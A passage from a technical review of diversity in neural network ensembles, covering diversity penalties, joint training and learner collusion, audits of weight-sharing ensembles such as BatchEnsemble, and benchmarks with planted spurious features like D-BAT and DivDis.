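Newer image experiments mostly agree with the results for large networks. *VICAL* (2026) studied a version of CIFAR-100 in which some classes have far fewer training images than others. Its ensemble had three members, one adjusted to favour common classes and another to favour rare ones. Stronger adjustments made the members' predictions more diverse but did not improve the ensemble's accuracy. With an explicit penalty, the more diverse ensembles were clearly less accurate. *Virtual neural networks* (2026) added a diversity loss to a design that trains many partial networks inside one larger network, and accuracy stayed at the level of random guessing during training. This result is weak evidence against penalties in general, since a badly chosen penalty weight could cause the same failure.

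*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) reports the test closest to modern language models, using small models that predict text one byte at a time. Two ensemble members shared the first five eighths of training. One then continued as usual, while the other was rewarded for predicting differently from it.

At a reward weight of 1, the spread between the members' predictions grew by a factor of 2.30 to 2.72, depending on model size. The members' average loss also rose, and this increase cancelled 93% to 106% of the added spread. The benefit was therefore small and inconsistent when the ensemble combined probabilities by a geometric mean. With the plain average that most ensembles use, the ensemble's loss got worse at every model size.

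This near-complete cancellation resembles the regression result of Brown and colleagues, in which the same term can increase ambiguity and raise member error by exactly the same amount. It is harder to explain by the ceiling on probabilities, because text often has several plausible continuations and a model with a few million weights should be unsure about many of them. These models should therefore resemble the small image classifiers that benefited from penalties, yet they gained almost nothing. This may be because the members separated late and had limited training left to find different, equally good solutions.

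No one appears to have tested a range of penalty strengths on large pretrained transformers, the networks behind current language models. Image benchmarks are a poor substitute because each photograph has one official label, and good networks get most of them right with high confidence. Under the ceiling argument, that is when a diversity penalty should do harm. Text generation and forecasting involve many questions with no single certain answer, so the balance between harmless and harmful disagreement could be different.

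Ordinary test images also cannot distinguish between two rules that fit the training images equally well. A penalty that made ensemble members learn both rules could look useless or slightly harmful on CIFAR-10 and still be valuable on data where the rules predict different labels.

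## Joint training and disagreement that cancels out

On ImageNet, training with a diversity weight of β = 1 did worse than training the networks separately with all eight network designs that Jeffares and colleagues tried. This is surprising because β = 1 minimises the loss of the averaged prediction, which is also how people score the finished ensemble. The table gives the percentage of test images that each ensemble classified correctly.

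| Network | Members | Independent training | Joint training | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 5 | 68.10 | 62.74 | −5.36 |
| ResNet-34 | 3 | 73.11 | 68.91 | −4.20 |
| DenseNet | 3 | 70.62 | 60.81 | −9.81 |
| ShuffleNet V2 (half width) | 10 | 61.00 | 53.41 | −7.59 |
| ShuffleNet V2 (full width) | 5 | 68.56 | 61.96 | −6.60 |
| SqueezeNet | 5 | 56.25 | 42.69 | −13.56 |
| MobileNet V3-small | 5 | 67.43 | 57.34 | −10.09 |
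| MobileViT | 3 | 61.29 | 54.69 | −6.60 |

Joint training could in principle find any set of members that independent training finds, so the lowest ensemble loss it can reach on the training data is no higher than with independent training. The problem must come from the solutions it finds in practice, or from how well they generalize to new data.

Lee and colleagues suggested in 2015 that all the members receive the same training signal. Jeffares and colleagues reply that this is true only when the ensemble averages raw scores. When it averages probabilities, the signals differ, but joint training still fails.

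Those signals also have a drawback, which follows from the gradients that Jeffares and colleagues derive. Suppose two members assign probabilities of 0.8 and 0.1 to the correct class. Under independent training, the gradients on their scores for that class have magnitudes of 0.10 and 0.45, so the weaker member learns faster. Joint training changes these to 0.18 and 0.10, which makes the stronger member learn faster. *Improving the Optimisation Landscape for Particle Mixtures* (2026), which studies the same blend of independent and joint training, draws a parallel with multiple choice learning, in which each example trains only the best of several models and some models may receive no signal.

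### Learner collusion

Jeffares and colleagues attribute the failure of joint training to learner collusion, in which members inflate their diversity by shifting their predictions in ways that cancel in the average. The resulting ensemble does worse on new data.

For squared error, shifts that cancel out add a training loss proportional to 1 − β, as in the earlier example of members at +c and −c. Joint training (β = 1) therefore neither rewards nor corrects these shifts, so any spread from the random initial weights or noisy training steps can remain and grow.

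### Three tests on regression data

To look for collusion, Jeffares and colleagues trained ensembles of 5 to 20 small networks on four tabular datasets (chemicals, weather, Facebook posts and abalone). They raised β from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, repeated everything ten times and measured the results on test data.

They first compared the diversity term with the ensemble's error. Diversity stayed fairly low for most values of β, then rose steeply near β = 1, often far above the ensemble's squared error. This rules out too much agreement as the reason jointly trained members fail, but it does not show that their disagreement is artificial, because useful disagreement can also be much larger than the error. If M members are right on average and make independent errors with variance s², the ensemble's squared error is s²/M and the diversity is s² − s²/M, which is M − 1 times as large, or nine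 times in an ensemble of ten.

In the next test, Jeffares and colleagues removed constant offsets. They calculated how far each member's predictions lay above or below the ensemble's on average, and subtracted that number from all of that member's predictions. The offsets sum to zero across members, so subtracting them doesn't change the ensemble's predictions. The researchers prove that no other set of constants that sums to zero removes more diversity. Near β = 1, the correction typically removed about half of the diversity.

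A constant offset is the same for every input, so it cannot reflect a difference in what the members learned about how the inputs relate to the target. The test therefore shows that not all of the measured diversity was genuine. The other half remains ambiguous, because members can cancel out without a constant offset. Suppose one of two members predicts 4, 2 and 3 above the ensemble on three inputs, and the other predicts equally far below. The diversity is 9.67, and removing the offset of 3 reduces it to 0.67. If the first member's differences are instead 3, −3 and 0, its average offset is zero and the correction removes nothing, even though the two members still cancel exactly.

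Finally, they dropped a random 20%, 40% or 60% of the members at test time, 100 times for each model. The error rose sharply near β = 1 but hardly changed at lower values. The sharp rise rules out the possibility that, near β = 1, every member predicts well alone and the others add only small improvements.

For squared error, however, this result adds little to the first. When K randomly chosen members out of M remain, the squared error rises on average by

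diversity × (M − K) / (K(M − 1))

because the average of a random subset varies around the full average by exactly that much. In an ensemble of ten whose diversity is nine times its error, losing two members raises the error by 25%. If the diversity is a hundred times the error, the same loss raises it by 278%. The dropping test translates the diversity term into practical damage, and most of the independent evidence for collusion comes from the offsets.

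### From cancelling shifts to worse predictions

Shifts that cancel perfectly leave the ensemble's prediction unchanged, so collusion alone cannot explain a higher test loss. On the Facebook data, diversity rose steeply near β = 1 but test error barely changed. Jeffares and colleagues suggest that a single feature held almost all the predictive information in that dataset, so losing genuine diversity did little harm. In their account, jointly trained members may compute the same function with different offsets. The ensemble would then overfit like a single model, without the protection of averaging different solutions.

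They tested this on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, tracking training and test losses over 100 passes through the data in six runs. The gap between the two losses grew much wider under joint training. The jointly trained ensembles learned more slowly, but their training loss eventually became low, so underfitting alone does not explain the problem. Diversity on the training images rose early, and the members' own losses fell only later.

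The wider gap is consistent with collusion, but any large network that overfits would also have one. A stronger test is to prevent collusion and see whether the ensemble improves. Jeffares and colleagues tried this by leaving random members out of each training batch, which makes it harder for the rest to rely on particular members. Diversity fell, as intended, but the ensemble got no better. Each member also trained on less data, which weakened it, so the experiment can't show whether collusion was harmful.

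In all their experiments, the damage appeared mainly as β approached 1. Ensembles of small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 had their lowest test loss at intermediate values of β. Partial joint training may therefore still be viable, although a weight of 0.9 lowered the ImageNet accuracy of Abe and colleagues' ResNet 18 ensembles by more than a percentage point.

### When joint training helps

Webb, Reynolds and colleagues (2019), in *To Ensemble or Not Ensemble*, varied the same weight in ensembles that average raw scores, and found that joint training sometimes helped a great deal. On FashionMNIST, an ensemble of 256 networks with four hidden units each had an error of 16.3% when trained independently and 10.3% when trained jointly at β = 0.95. A single network with the same total number of parameters had an error of 10.2%.

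The advantage disappeared with larger members. The table gives CIFAR-100 error rates for ensembles of DenseNets that all used about the same memory.

| Ensemble | β = 0 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.9 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 smaller networks | 25.0 | 23.5 | 25.9 | 29.6 |
| 8 medium networks | 19.9 | 20.0 | 22.4 | 25.7 |
| 4 larger networks | 17.8 | 18.8 | 20.3 | 22.1 |

Webb and colleagues conclude that joint training fails when the members have more capacity than the task requires. That is hard to reconcile with the later ImageNet results, in which joint training hurt SqueezeNet the most, even though SqueezeNet is a small network and the task has 1,000 classes.

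Jeffares and colleagues also observed a failure that looks different from offsetting shifts. In jointly trained DenseNets, one member performed well and all the others performed poorly, on both training and test data. The member with the lowest error after three passes through the data always became dominant, so a user could spot the problem early and stop training. They regard this dominance as a symptom of collusion. It could equally come from unequal learning, since a member that already fits the data can lower the ensemble's loss on its own, leaving the others close to their initial weights. Either way, the diversity term is large because one good member and several bad ones disagree a lot.

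The tiny networks had no dominant member, but at β = 1 they depended heavily on one another. At β = 0.99 the ensemble was just as accurate and could lose more than half of its members without becoming less so. Giving the members' spread a hundredth of its usual weight was apparently enough to keep them usable on their own. Webb and colleagues say training may be numerically difficult in this range. The curvature of the loss when all outputs move together is 1/(1 − β) times the curvature when they move apart, which is a factor of 100 at β = 0.99. They suggest that optimisers that use curvature might behave differently, but did not test any.

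Their paper also showed that one apparent success of joint training came from networks that had trained independently. Dutt and colleagues had reported excellent results from averaging the members' log-probabilities during training, but their code never rescaled the averages into proper probabilities. Without that step, the loss is just the average of the members' own losses.

### An objection from brain recordings

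Özdogan, Bronstein and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Averaging During Training Sets a New State of the Art*, dispute the collusion explanation. They correctly point out that any changes in the members that cancel out and leave the joint loss unchanged raise the average member loss by as much as they raise diversity, so collusion does not lower the joint loss on the training set. This counts against the claim that joint training maximises diversity, but joint training could still let diversity drift.

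They also report a case where training on an average works. The task is to identify speech sounds from magnetic recordings of the brain, which are so noisy that a prediction has to combine many recordings of the same sound. With groups of 100 recordings, training on the averaged raw scores reached a balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over classes) of 64.1%. Averaging the recordings first gave 56.5%, and training on single recordings and averaging the predictions afterwards gave 11.3%. On a different task with imagined digits, averaging the predictions afterwards did better, with 52.6% against 41.8%.

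The result shows that predictions trained only to be right on average can generalise. It is weaker evidence about ensembles, because a single network processed every recording. The recordings have no fixed place in their group, so the network cannot permanently shift one "member" up and another down. Such shifts are the simplest form of collusion, and they accounted for half of the diversity in the regression tests.

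### Joint tuning with independent training

An ensemble's loss can also guide training without entering the gradients. Fredsgaard and Schmidt trained each member on its own loss, as in a standard deep ensemble. They used the ensemble's loss on validation data only to choose three settings: weight decay (a penalty on large weights), when to stop training, and the temperature (a number that divides the raw scores to make predictions more or less confident). Practitioners usually choose all three for a single network.

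The clearest gain came from stopping all members once the ensemble no longer improved, instead of stopping each at its own best point. This lowered the ensemble's error and log loss on image, graph, tabular and text data. Members trained for longer this way, and their own log loss generally got worse, as Sollich and Krogh's early theory would suggest. Diversity rose for the text networks, stayed about the same for the image and graph networks, and fell for the tabular networks, whose ensembles still improved.

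Weight decay mattered less. In three of the four tasks, tuning it for the ensemble gave a weaker penalty than tuning it for a single network. The weaker penalty cut the error from 19.22% to 18.47% on the graphs and from 3.31% to 3.16% on the tabular data, where calibration became slightly worse. On CIFAR-10 it improved calibration but not the error, and for text both ways of tuning gave the same value. One shared temperature generally worked better than a separate one for each member, although it could harm calibration on the graphs.

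Joint tuning avoids collusion because it only chooses among a few settings, so no gradient trains one member to offset another's error. It requires validation data that no member has trained on. Tuning weight decay jointly also requires training a whole ensemble for every candidate value, while joint early stopping adds almost no computation when the members train in parallel.

### Checks to report with a diversity score

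In their regression experiments, Jeffares and colleagues measured the inflated diversity on test data. Testing on held-out data reveals disagreement that exists only on the training set, but cancelling offsets carry over to new inputs. Two members that compute f + 5 and f − 5 differ by 10 on every input, even though they have learned the same rule. A higher diversity score on test data is therefore not evidence that members have learned different rules.

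Researchers who claim to have increased diversity should report the ensemble's loss and the average member loss on the same held-out inputs, next to those of an independently trained ensemble of the same size. If member loss rose as much as diversity, the extra disagreement did not improve the ensemble. Listing each member's accuracy would also reveal a dominant member, which an average can hide.

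For regression, the study should also report the diversity that remains after removing constant offsets. A stricter version would fit each member's predictions as a straight-line function of the ensemble's and count only the residuals as diversity. This would also exclude the disagreement between members that compute 1.5f and 0.5f, which cancels too but need not appear as an offset. The dropping test is more important for classifiers than for regression models, because the formula above does not determine the test's result for classifiers.

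When the training loss includes the ensemble's prediction, another easy check is to treat that prediction as a fixed number during training, so that no member can lower the loss by moving the average. *Semi-Supervised Learning for Molecular Graphs via Ensemble Consensus* (2026) compared this with normal training. On one molecular property, the ensemble's error was 0.0190 with normal training and 0.0191 with the fixed prediction, and the members' own errors were 0.0196 and 0.0197. Large shifts that cancelled out in the average would have pushed the members' errors far above the ensemble's.

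An ensemble could pass all these checks even if its members rely on the same rule and differ only in small, harmless errors. Telling different rules apart requires inputs on which they give different answers.

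## Audits of whether members really differ

An audit measures how much an ensemble's trained members disagree, on ordinary test inputs and on inputs unlike the training data. Audits matter most when members share weights to save memory or computation, because such members may differ very little.

### BatchEnsemble

Wen, Tran and Ba proposed BatchEnsemble in 2020. Its members share one set of weights, and each member has only two short vectors of its own per layer, one that rescales the layer's inputs and one that rescales its outputs. For a layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs, a four-member BatchEnsemble stores 266,240 numbers, compared with 1,048,576 weights for four separate networks.

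*Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (January 2026) audited a four-member BatchEnsemble trained on handwritten digits, using a small network with hidden layers of 64, 32 and 16 units. The test inputs were ordinary digits, corrupted digits and pictures of clothing. On all three, the members almost never disagreed on the class, while those of an ordinary four-member deep ensemble often did. The BatchEnsemble members' weights were also nearly identical, with a cosine similarity close to 1.

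Training seems to have made the members more similar. The entries of their scaling vectors began as random numbers with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, which gives two members an expected cosine similarity of about 1/1.25² = 0.64 before training.

The audit repeated the comparison with a much larger network, ResNet-18, trained on CIFAR-10. In the table, disagreement is the entropy difference, and Monte Carlo dropout uses four passes through one network. The AUROC measures how well the highest averaged probability separates house numbers from CIFAR-10 photographs.

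| Method | Accuracy, clean (%) | Accuracy, corrupted (%) | Disagreement, clean | Disagreement, corrupted | Disagreement, house numbers | AUROC, house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 94.1 | 55.8 | – | – | – | 0.893 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 93.6 | 57.8 | 0.022 | 0.088 | 0.122 | 0.884 |
| Deep ensemble | 95.2 | 57.5 | 0.037 | 0.176 | 0.277 | 0.924 |
| BatchEnsemble | 93.8 | 54.7 | 0.002 | 0.008 | 0.010 | 0.888 |

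On the house-number data, the deep ensemble's members disagreed about 28 times as much as BatchEnsemble's. BatchEnsemble also scored about the same as the single network on every task. It saved little training time because every member still had to process all the data. Training took 61 minutes, compared with 75 for the deep ensemble and 15 for one network.

The audit's theoretical explanation, that BatchEnsemble can reach only a vanishingly small fraction of the weight settings available to separate networks, is weaker than its measurements. Even a small set of weight settings can produce very different functions. For example, scaling vectors of zeros and ones could switch off different units in each member. The problem may be training, which does not reward members for differing.

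A more flexible version, with separate scaling inside each convolution filter, raised disagreement between members on house numbers from 0.010 to 0.043 and the detection score from 0.888 to 0.911, but it lowered accuracy on corrupted images from 54.7% to 52.1%.

Wen and colleagues had reported much better results with wider and deeper networks trained for 250 to 375 passes through the data, compared with 75 in the audit. They did not measure disagreement, so their gains could have come from the extra capacity. Benchmark scores that Şuteu and Şerban reproduce from earlier work also suggest that network size matters. On CIFAR-100, BatchEnsemble with ResNet-50 reached 66.6%, far below the 78.3% of a single network, but with the larger WideResNet it reached 82.3%, above the single network's 80.3%. It is still not known whether the members of the larger ensemble disagree.

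### Rewarding disagreement on blurred images

One way to repair an ensemble whose members have become too similar is to reward them for disagreeing on inputs where disagreement doesn't reduce accuracy. Anumasa, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection*, did this for spiking neural networks, which use brief pulses to communicate between units and can save energy on suitable hardware. They froze a trained network and attached five small classifiers, or heads, as the ensemble's members.

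They chose the inputs by first testing five independently trained networks on clean and altered satellite images. Disagreement was 0.023 on clean images, 0.033 after a quarter turn and 0.288 after heavy blurring. Blurring produced more disagreement than random noise, which gave 0.252, and it also kept the coarse layout of the scene.

During training, each image had a 30% chance of being blurred. The heads learned to classify the clean images, while the loss rewarded them for disagreeing on the blurred ones, which had no labels. The unfamiliar test inputs in the table are aerial photographs from another collection. Every row except the first for each network type uses five heads per frozen network.

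| Network type and ensemble | Accuracy (%) | AUROC, entropy | AUROC, disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, five full networks | 98.4 | 0.955 | 0.952 |
| Transformer, three networks, ordinary heads | 98.4 | 0.956 | 0.933 |
| Transformer, three networks, disagreeing heads | 98.3 | 0.975 | 0.960 |
| Transformer, one network, disagreeing heads | 97.6 | 0.949 | 0.947 |
| Convolutional, five full networks | 98.6 | 0.923 | 0.918 |
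| Convolutional, three networks, ordinary heads | 98.5 | 0.917 | 0.913 |
| Convolutional, three networks, disagreeing heads | 98.5 | 0.925 | 0.927 |
| Convolutional, one network, disagreeing heads | 98.1 | 0.901 | 0.908 |

With three frozen networks, the reward made disagreement a clearly better signal for the transformer and a slightly better one for the convolutional network, while barely changing accuracy. The ensemble of three also matched or beat five full networks on this test with about 38% fewer parameters.

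The advantage was less consistent at a fixed alarm threshold. On satellite images whose classes overlapped with the training classes, with the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, the convolutional ensemble with disagreeing heads also accepted 39% of unfamiliar ones, compared with 31% for five full networks.

The detection scores show that disagreement became more useful, but they don't measure how much it grew. They also don't isolate disagreement as the cause of the improvement, because the heads rewarded for disagreeing were trained on blurred images and the ordinary heads were not. For the transformer, the entropy of the averaged prediction was still the better detector after training for disagreement. A control that only trained heads to be unsure on blurred images would show whether the heads need to differ from one another.

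### Controlling how members share features

In Şuteu and Şerban's temperature method, members also share one network, but training rewards them for using different features. The similarity of the members' scaling factors tracked the diversity term and also the entropy-based measure of disagreement, with correlations between −0.86 and −0.96 depending on the network. Members that share nearly all their weights can therefore disagree if they are trained to.

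The task scores depended on whether the shared network trained together with the members. On CIFAR-100 with ResNet-50, four members trained from scratch reached 80.8% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.807 for unfamiliar images, close to the deep ensemble's 80.9% and 0.808. With WideResNet, they reached 84.4% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.826, compared with the deep ensemble's 82.5% and 0.679. The WideResNet comparison is less convincing because the deep ensemble's scores came from earlier work and included an unusually large calibration error of 22.9%, worse than the single network's 15.6%.

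Şuteu and Şerban got different results when they converted a pretrained vision transformer into an ensemble. The table gives their results on ImageNet. The two AUROC columns are for unfamiliar images that are either similar to the training images (near) or very different from them (far). The adapter ensemble gives each member its own small trainable matrices, which are added to a frozen network.

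| Method | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error (%) | AUROC, near | AUROC, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 82.1 | 4.1 | 0.790 | 0.881 |
| Four full networks | 83.7 | 1.3 | 0.802 | 0.902 |
| Adapter ensemble | 83.3 | 6.1 | 0.809 | 0.918 |
| Temperature-controlled ensemble | 82.3 | 1.1 | 0.780 | 0.892 |

The temperature-controlled ensemble was the best calibrated, but it was only slightly more accurate than the single network and worse at detecting unfamiliar images that resemble the training data. Şuteu and Şerban explain this by splitting epistemic uncertainty into two parts, one from varying the features that a network extracts and one from varying how it weights them. Their ensemble members share one feature extractor, so they can differ only in the weighting. Different weightings can produce useful disagreement about a corrupted photograph if the extractor represents it reasonably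 well, but they can't recover information that the extractor missed about what makes an image unfamiliar.

Packed Ensembles, which divide a network into separate, narrower members, showed the opposite trade-off in a comparison. Going from 4 to 16 members on CIFAR-100 lowered accuracy from 81.2% to 74.9%, because each member became too narrow. The AUROC for detecting unfamiliar images rose from 0.823 to 0.842.

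### Training randomness and data resampling

*Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) measured how much of the disagreement between members comes from the random seed, which sets the initial weights and data order, and how much comes from the choice of training data. The experiment trained a separate deep ensemble on each of several reweighted versions of each dataset, so disagreement within an ensemble reflects the seeds and disagreement between the ensembles' averages reflects the data.

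| Task | Members per ensemble | Data part relative to seed part | Deep ensemble relative to seed part | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 10 | 0.21 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| ImageNet photographs | 4 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Skin lesions | 10 | 0.55 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| News topics | 10 | 0.42 | 0.88 | 0.96 |

The first two numerical comparisons are slopes fitted across test inputs. The last column shows how similarly the ordinary deep ensemble and the seed part ranked those inputs. Seeds contributed more than data in every task, and the deep ensemble captured most of the seed part.

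The true contribution of the data may be even smaller. An average over a few members still contains some seed noise, so the averages of two ensembles differ even if their data are identical. When disagreements are small, this adds about 1/M to the ratio for ensembles of M members. That would account for 0.25 of the 0.50 on ImageNet and 0.10 of the ratios in the other tasks. But reweighting may understate the effect of collecting new data, since the weights may have little effect on a network that fits every example almost perfectly.

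The paper suggests that training a larger ensemble may reduce uncertainty more effectively than collecting data. This is reasonable advice for reducing noise in the averaged prediction, but more members can't supply information the dataset lacks. In the examples Young constructed, the members' disagreement also does not track the true epistemic uncertainty. The paper's link between its estimate and Bayesian uncertainty assumes a correctly specified model with identifiable weights, which the paper acknowledges is doubtful for deep networks.

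### Cross-validation ensembles

In medical imaging, many ensembles come from cross-validation. To estimate accuracy, a researcher splits the data into five parts and trains five networks, each without one of the parts. The five networks can then be used as an ensemble. Each has a different seed and is trained on a different 80% of the cases.

*Lost in the Folds* (Kirscher, Bujotzek and colleagues, 2026) examined 14 studies of uncertainty in image segmentation, the task of outlining organs or lesions. Ten reported using deep ensembles, but seven of those had used cross-validation ensembles.

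Kirscher and colleagues then compared the two kinds, with five members each, on pelvic MRI scans, abdominal CT scans and photographs of the retina. Several experts had outlined each image. The table shows the overlap between the ensemble's outline and the experts' consensus, the calibration error, and a referral score that is lower when disagreement identifies the badly segmented cases. All values are multiplied by 100.

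| Images and ensemble | Overlap | Calibration error | Referral score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRI, cross-validation | 84.6 | 19.3 | 9.7 |
| MRI, deep ensemble | 85.2 | 16.7 | 9.3 |
| CT, cross-validation | 93.5 | 19.6 | 4.6 |
| CT, deep ensemble | 93.6 | 18.3 | 4.4 |
| Retina, cross-validation | 93.1 | 19.9 | 5.7 |
| Retina, deep ensemble | 93.2 | 17.9 | 5.5 |

The deep ensembles were better calibrated on all three datasets, and the differences were statistically significant. Kirscher and colleagues also conclude that deep ensembles are better at finding failures, but none of the differences in the referral score was significant. For CT and retinal images, the cross-validation ensembles' uncertainty maps were slightly better at showing where experts disagreed, with correlations of 0.503 against 0.492 for CT and 0.737 against 0.729 for retinal images.

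The deep ensembles had another advantage, because each of their members trained on all the data. Training five networks with different seeds on the same 80% of the data would separate this advantage from the effect of varying the data. If seeds cause most of the disagreement here too, as they did in the classification tasks, that would help explain why the two kinds of ensemble gave similar results.

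### Ensembles of ensembles and wider networks

Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, argues that epistemic uncertainty, measured as disagreement, can collapse as models grow. The argument starts with an ensemble whose members are also ensembles. If each member averages 12 networks, the variance between members is a twelfth of the variance between single networks.

Kirsch divided 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10 into groups of different sizes. As the groups grew, they disagreed less with each other on images of house numbers, and using that disagreement to detect those images slowly became less effective. Total disagreement among the networks is the sum of disagreement between groups and within them, so averaging within groups only moved disagreement inside the groups, where anyone with access to the individual networks can still measure it.

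Kirsch's more important hypothesis is that a wide network averages over many internal parts in a similar way, so the parts' disagreement doesn't show in its output. In ensembles of ten small networks trained on handwritten digits, disagreement fell as the networks became wider, on familiar and unfamiliar images alike, while accuracy stayed about the same. The gap in disagreement between digits and clothing pictures narrowed, but the ranking of the images did not suffer, and detection of the clothing pictures as unfamiliar improved slightly. Fellaji and Pennerath, who had observed the same fall in disagreement earlier in 2024, found that detection became clearly worse for networks trained on CIFAR-10.

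To look for hidden members, Kirsch selected ten different subsets of weights from one wide network. The subsets disagreed nearly as much as the members of a separately trained ensemble of the same width. But the selection explicitly rewarded differences between subsets, so the result shows only that varied networks can be extracted from a large one. The extracted networks' averaged prediction was also worse at detecting unfamiliar images than the original network's entropy. Kirsch acknowledges that the results do not prove the hypothesis that the large network was averaging hidden members.

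Kirsch also relates the collapse to the theory of infinitely wide networks, saying that every initialisation leads to the same function. That is true only if the networks' initial outputs are zero. In He and colleagues' formula, the random initial function remains part of the trained function, so infinitely wide networks can still disagree away from the training data.

### A proof for models with fixed features

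Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, study models with fixed random hidden features, where training sets only the output weights. Each model has more features than training points and fits the data with the smallest possible output weights. They prove that the average prediction of infinitely many such models exactly equals the prediction of one infinitely wide model.

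If the features are normally distributed, the reason is short. The features at a new input x are a fixed linear combination of the features at the training inputs, plus independent noise with mean zero. The combination produces the infinitely wide model's prediction, and the noise averages out across members. With D features and N training points, the variance between members is

v(x) × c / (D − N − 1)

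where v(x) is the posterior variance of the corresponding Bayesian model and c depends on the training data but not on x. With 100 training points, going from 201 to 1,101 features cuts the members' variance to a tenth, although v(x) stays the same.

The variance therefore measures how far a member's prediction would move, on average, if the member became infinitely wide. In this special case it still ranks inputs in the same order as the Bayesian model does, but its scale is wrong. Dern and colleagues argue that in general the variance does not represent uncertainty in any conventional sense.

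The result is exact without a penalty on the output weights and approximate with a small one. It does not cover networks that learn their features, where members can differ in what they extract from an input.

### Does disagreement add anything?

An ensemble's members could disagree widely without their disagreement adding much information beyond their own uncertainty. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues raised this possibility in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (2022), which preceded their study of penalties. They compared familiar and unfamiliar images on which the members were, on average, equally unsure, and found that the members disagreed by similar amounts on both. Disagreement therefore added little to the members' own uncertainty as a way to detect unfamiliar images. They also found that a single larger network could match an ensemble's uncertainty estimates and its robustness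 to changed data.

A two-class example shows how this can happen. Suppose the members' raw scores vary by the same small variance t² on every input. If p is the average probability of one class, the entropy-based disagreement is approximately

p(1 − p)t²/2

Disagreement between members' probabilities is about 25 times as large at p = 0.5 as at p = 0.99, even when their scores vary equally. It therefore adds information beyond the average probability only when the spread of the scores changes, for example by growing on unfamiliar inputs.

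Later comparisons partly agree. BatchEnsemble detected house numbers about as well as a single network, and its members hardly disagreed. For the five full spiking networks, entropy and disagreement were almost equally good detectors. In the repulsion experiments, however, disagreement was the better detector for plain deep ensembles trained on clothing pictures, while entropy was better for those trained on CIFAR-10.

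These head-to-head scores don't settle the question, because a weaker signal can still add information to a stronger one. Abe and colleagues' comparison at equal member uncertainty addresses it more directly, but only for ordinary deep ensembles of image classifiers. Their result may not hold for data with many ambiguous cases, such as the digits Steger and colleagues used. Members can be unsure about an ambiguous input of a familiar kind, and their disagreement may be needed to distinguish it from an unfamiliar one.

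## Tests with two planted explanations

Audits measure how much members disagree, but on ordinary data nobody knows which other rules the members could have learned. Researchers therefore plant a second rule in the training data. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) illustrates the idea with photographs in which every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand. One classifier could recognise the animals and another the backgrounds, and both would get every training photograph right. Such data are underspecified, meaning that several rules fit them equally well.

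A popular version of the test uses images that join a handwritten digit to a small photograph. In training, a 0 always appears with a car and belongs to class A, while a 1 always appears with a truck and belongs to class B. At test time, the experimenter pairs digits and vehicles at random and labels each image by its vehicle. A network that has learned only the digits will be right half the time, by chance. An ensemble member that scores well above 50% must have learned something about the vehicles.

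### Why random restarts miss the second rule

Ordinary networks learn the digits. Shah and colleagues showed in 2020 that networks have a simplicity bias: they tend to rely on the simplest feature that predicts the labels, and may ignore a more complex one that predicts them equally well. They measured a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify well with it.

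A new random start changes the initial weights, but the digits are still easier to learn than the vehicles. Once a network classifies every training image by its digit, its loss is almost zero, so further training does little to teach it anything else. *Evading the Simplicity Bias* (Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues, 2021) tested this with collages of a handwritten digit, a house number, a piece of clothing and a photograph, each of which predicted the label on its own. The researchers trained 32 networks at a time, repeated this five times, and tried several common forms of regularisation. Every network used only the handwritten digit, and scored no better than chance when only one of the other images predicted the label.

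### Penalising similar input gradients

A network's input gradient gives the change in its output for a small change in each input value, so it indicates which parts of the input matter to the prediction. *Ensembles of Locally Independent Prediction Models* (2019) is an early example of a method that makes members differ through their gradients. Teney and colleagues train many small classifiers on features h, often from a shared network, and minimise

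sum of the members' classification losses + λ × sum of (∇gᵢ · ∇gⱼ) over all pairs of members and training examples

where ∇gᵢ is the gradient of member i's highest class score with respect to h.

Let d stand for the digit and v for the vehicle, each +1 for class A and −1 for class B. In training d always equals v, so members that compute 2d, 2v and d + v give identical scores. Their gradients with respect to d and v are (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1). If the ensemble already has a member that computes 2d, a second member that computes 2d adds 4 to the penalty, one that computes d + v adds 2, and one that computes 2v adds 0.

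This penalty needs no unlabelled data. A small move away from a training input changes a member's prediction by roughly the gradient times the distance moved. Members with different gradients can therefore make the same predictions on the training data but different ones away from it.

However, Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022) point out in *Agree to Disagree* that two members can have orthogonal gradients and still use the same information, for example if one looks at the top half of a digit and the other at the bottom half. When they tried the penalty with two members, it either reduced accuracy or barely helped the members use the harder feature. They add that more members might do better, since Teney and colleagues trained up to 96.

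### Disagreement on unlabelled data

Two other methods use unlabelled inputs on which the planted features conflict. Pagliardini and colleagues call theirs D-BAT, for diversity-by-disagreement training. It trains the members in turn, starting with an ordinary network. The next member minimises

classification loss on the labelled data + α × average of −log[p₁(A)p₂(B) + p₁(B)p₂(A)] over the unlabelled data

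where p₁ and p₂ are the two members' probabilities. The expression in brackets is the probability that two labels, one drawn from each member's prediction, differ. If both members give class A a probability of 0.95, the penalty is 2.35 in natural logarithms. If the new member lowers its probability to 0.05, the penalty falls to 0.10.

D-BAT tries to find the rule that fits the training data but disagrees most with the ordinary network on the unlabelled data. It does this because, if the correct rule also fits the training data, the network's error on the unlabelled data cannot exceed that disagreement.

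DivDis, the method of Lee and colleagues, trains several heads on one shared network at the same time. Its loss has three parts:

sum of the heads' classification losses + λ₁ × mutual information between heads + λ₂ × deviation from the expected label proportions

Mutual information measures how much one head's prediction reveals about another's, and is zero when the two are independent. Lee and colleagues chose independence over plain disagreement because a head that always gives the opposite answer to another still relies on the same feature. The last part of the loss discourages a head from giving every unlabelled input the same label.

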